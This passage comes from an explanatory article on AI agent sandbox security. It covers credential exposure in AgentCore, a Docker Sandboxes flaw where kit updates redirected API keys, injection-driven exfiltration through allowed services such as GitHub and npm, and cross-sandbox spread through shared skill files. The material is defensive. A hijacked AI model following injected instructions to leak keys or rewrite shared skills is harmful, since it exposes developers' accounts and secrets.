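In September 2026, Infosecurity Magazine's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* reported another problem with the interpreter. A fault in AWS's software for installing packages let a malicious package name run commands in the sandbox. The commands again stayed inside the microVM, but if the customer had attached a role, they could read its temporary credentials. AWS's first fix was incomplete, so it released a second. Customers whose code didn't need access to AWS could have avoided exposing credentials by attaching no role.

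### Docker Sandboxes: keys sent to unapproved destinations

Keeping a key on the host protects it only if the proxy sends it to the right place. In Docker Sandboxes, a packaged agent configuration, called a kit, lists the services that should receive each key. The developer approves these destinations when first using the kit.

The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API* (2026) describes a flaw that Peyton Kennedy of the security company Endor Labs found in this process. Docker recorded the approved destinations but never checked the record afterwards. It checked only that the developer had approved the service by name, then sent the key wherever the current version of the kit specified.

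An attacker who controlled a kit could therefore get a harmless version approved, then change the destination in an update. The developer would see no new approval request, and the log would show an allowed connection with no sign that it had carried a key. The proxy outside the microVM would send the key, so the hostile code wouldn't need to escape the microVM.

Kennedy demonstrated this with a dummy Anthropic key and a test server on his own machine. He didn't test the twelve other services that used the same mechanism, which included OpenAI and GitHub. The flaw, CVE-2026-136998, entered the product with the approval system in September 2026. Docker fixed it on November 30 in version 0.55.0, which, according to PCQuest, enforces the approved destinations.

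The Hacker News reported no known attacks. Under the newer of two scoring systems, Kennedy rated the severity at 6.9 and Docker at 5.6. They disagreed over whether to count damage to the account that the stolen key unlocks. That account is probably a developer's main concern, since an attacker with a stolen GitHub key could change the developer's projects while the sandbox remained intact.

This was a supply-chain attack, and an ordinary injection in an email couldn't have changed the kit's destinations. The flaw shows why a remembered approval should cover an exact destination, and why the software has to compare that destination with the one it is about to use.

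### When the user and the attacker need the same channel

Even a sandbox without such flaws has to permit the actions that the user's task requires. Suppose a developer wants an agent to publish a change on GitHub, and an injection tells the agent to publish a secret there. Both requests go to an approved service with a valid key. Let φ(*r*) stand for everything the sandbox can see about a request *r*, and let *D* be its decision. If the user's request $r_u$ and the attacker's request $r_a$ look the same to the sandbox, then

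$$\varphi(r_u) = \varphi(r_a) \quad \Rightarrow \quad D(\varphi(r_u)) = D(\varphi(r_a))$$

A sandbox that controls access only by site must allow or block every request to that site. Sandlock can also restrict the type of web request and the part of the site it reaches, so a company could let an agent download packages but not upload them. For encrypted traffic, this works only if the program in the sandbox trusts a certificate that lets Sandlock read its requests. These rules still can't distinguish an upload containing the requested fix from an upload to the same project containing a key disguised as ordinary text.

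eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA NemoClaw Research Highlights AI Sandbox Exfiltration Risks* describes attacks that used this weakness. Researchers got keys out of an OpenShell sandbox through GitHub and npm, a public collection of software packages, both of which the policy allowed. OpenShell had stopped the leak in Red Hat's test because that policy allowed only one destination, the server running the agent's model. A coding agent limited in that way couldn't download packages or publish its work.

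Default allowlists can also be broader than users expect. Docker warns that one of its default entries covers many Google services besides those for AI. If an approved service lets anyone open an account, an attacker may be able to receive data through an account there, without owning a suspicious website.

### Splitting a task across sandboxes

A company can narrow the permitted channel by splitting a task across sandboxes, so that the code exposed to untrusted text can't reach secrets or the network. Wang and Zheng's Sandlock does this by giving each stage its own limits on files and network access. Each stage passes its output to the next through a pipe, a one-way connection between programs.

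Suppose the office assistant has to add a supplier's costs to the confidential Project X budget and email the total to the manager. The supplier's spreadsheet may contain an injection. The company could divide the work as follows:

| Stage | What it receives | Files it can read | Where it can send data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract the costs | The supplier's spreadsheet | No company files | The calculation stage |
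| Calculate the total | The extracted numbers | The Project X budget | The mail stage |
| Send the total | One number | No company files | The manager's address |

If malicious content in the spreadsheet hijacks the code in the extraction stage, that code can't open the budget or contact the attacker. In a single sandbox with access to the spreadsheet, the budget and the network, it could do both. The limits apply to any program the model writes in that stage, so they can enforce the separation that the dual-LLM and CaMeL designs require.

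Wang and Zheng warn that Sandlock controls what each stage can reach but doesn't check the data passed between stages. The extraction stage could still pass on a false cost, or even instructions if the next stage used a model to read free text. The company therefore needs ordinary code between the stages to reject anything except numbers in a sensible range.

Second, whoever divides the task must divide it correctly. A mail stage that could open the budget and write to any address would bring back much of the danger. Some tasks are hard to divide. An agent that fixes a bug from a stranger's report may need the report, the private code and the test results together, and may not know which files matter until it has read them. It can write and test the fix without network access, and a separate stage can publish the result, but someone still has to check the fix for hidden data or harmful code.

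Shared storage can let an attack spread between sandboxes that a company meant to keep apart. Docker lets several sandboxes share one store of skill files. If a hijacked agent can write to the store, it can change instructions that an agent in another sandbox later follows, even if the second sandbox can only read them. Docker therefore treats all sandboxes that share the store as one trust boundary, and users can exclude a sandbox from the store when they create it.
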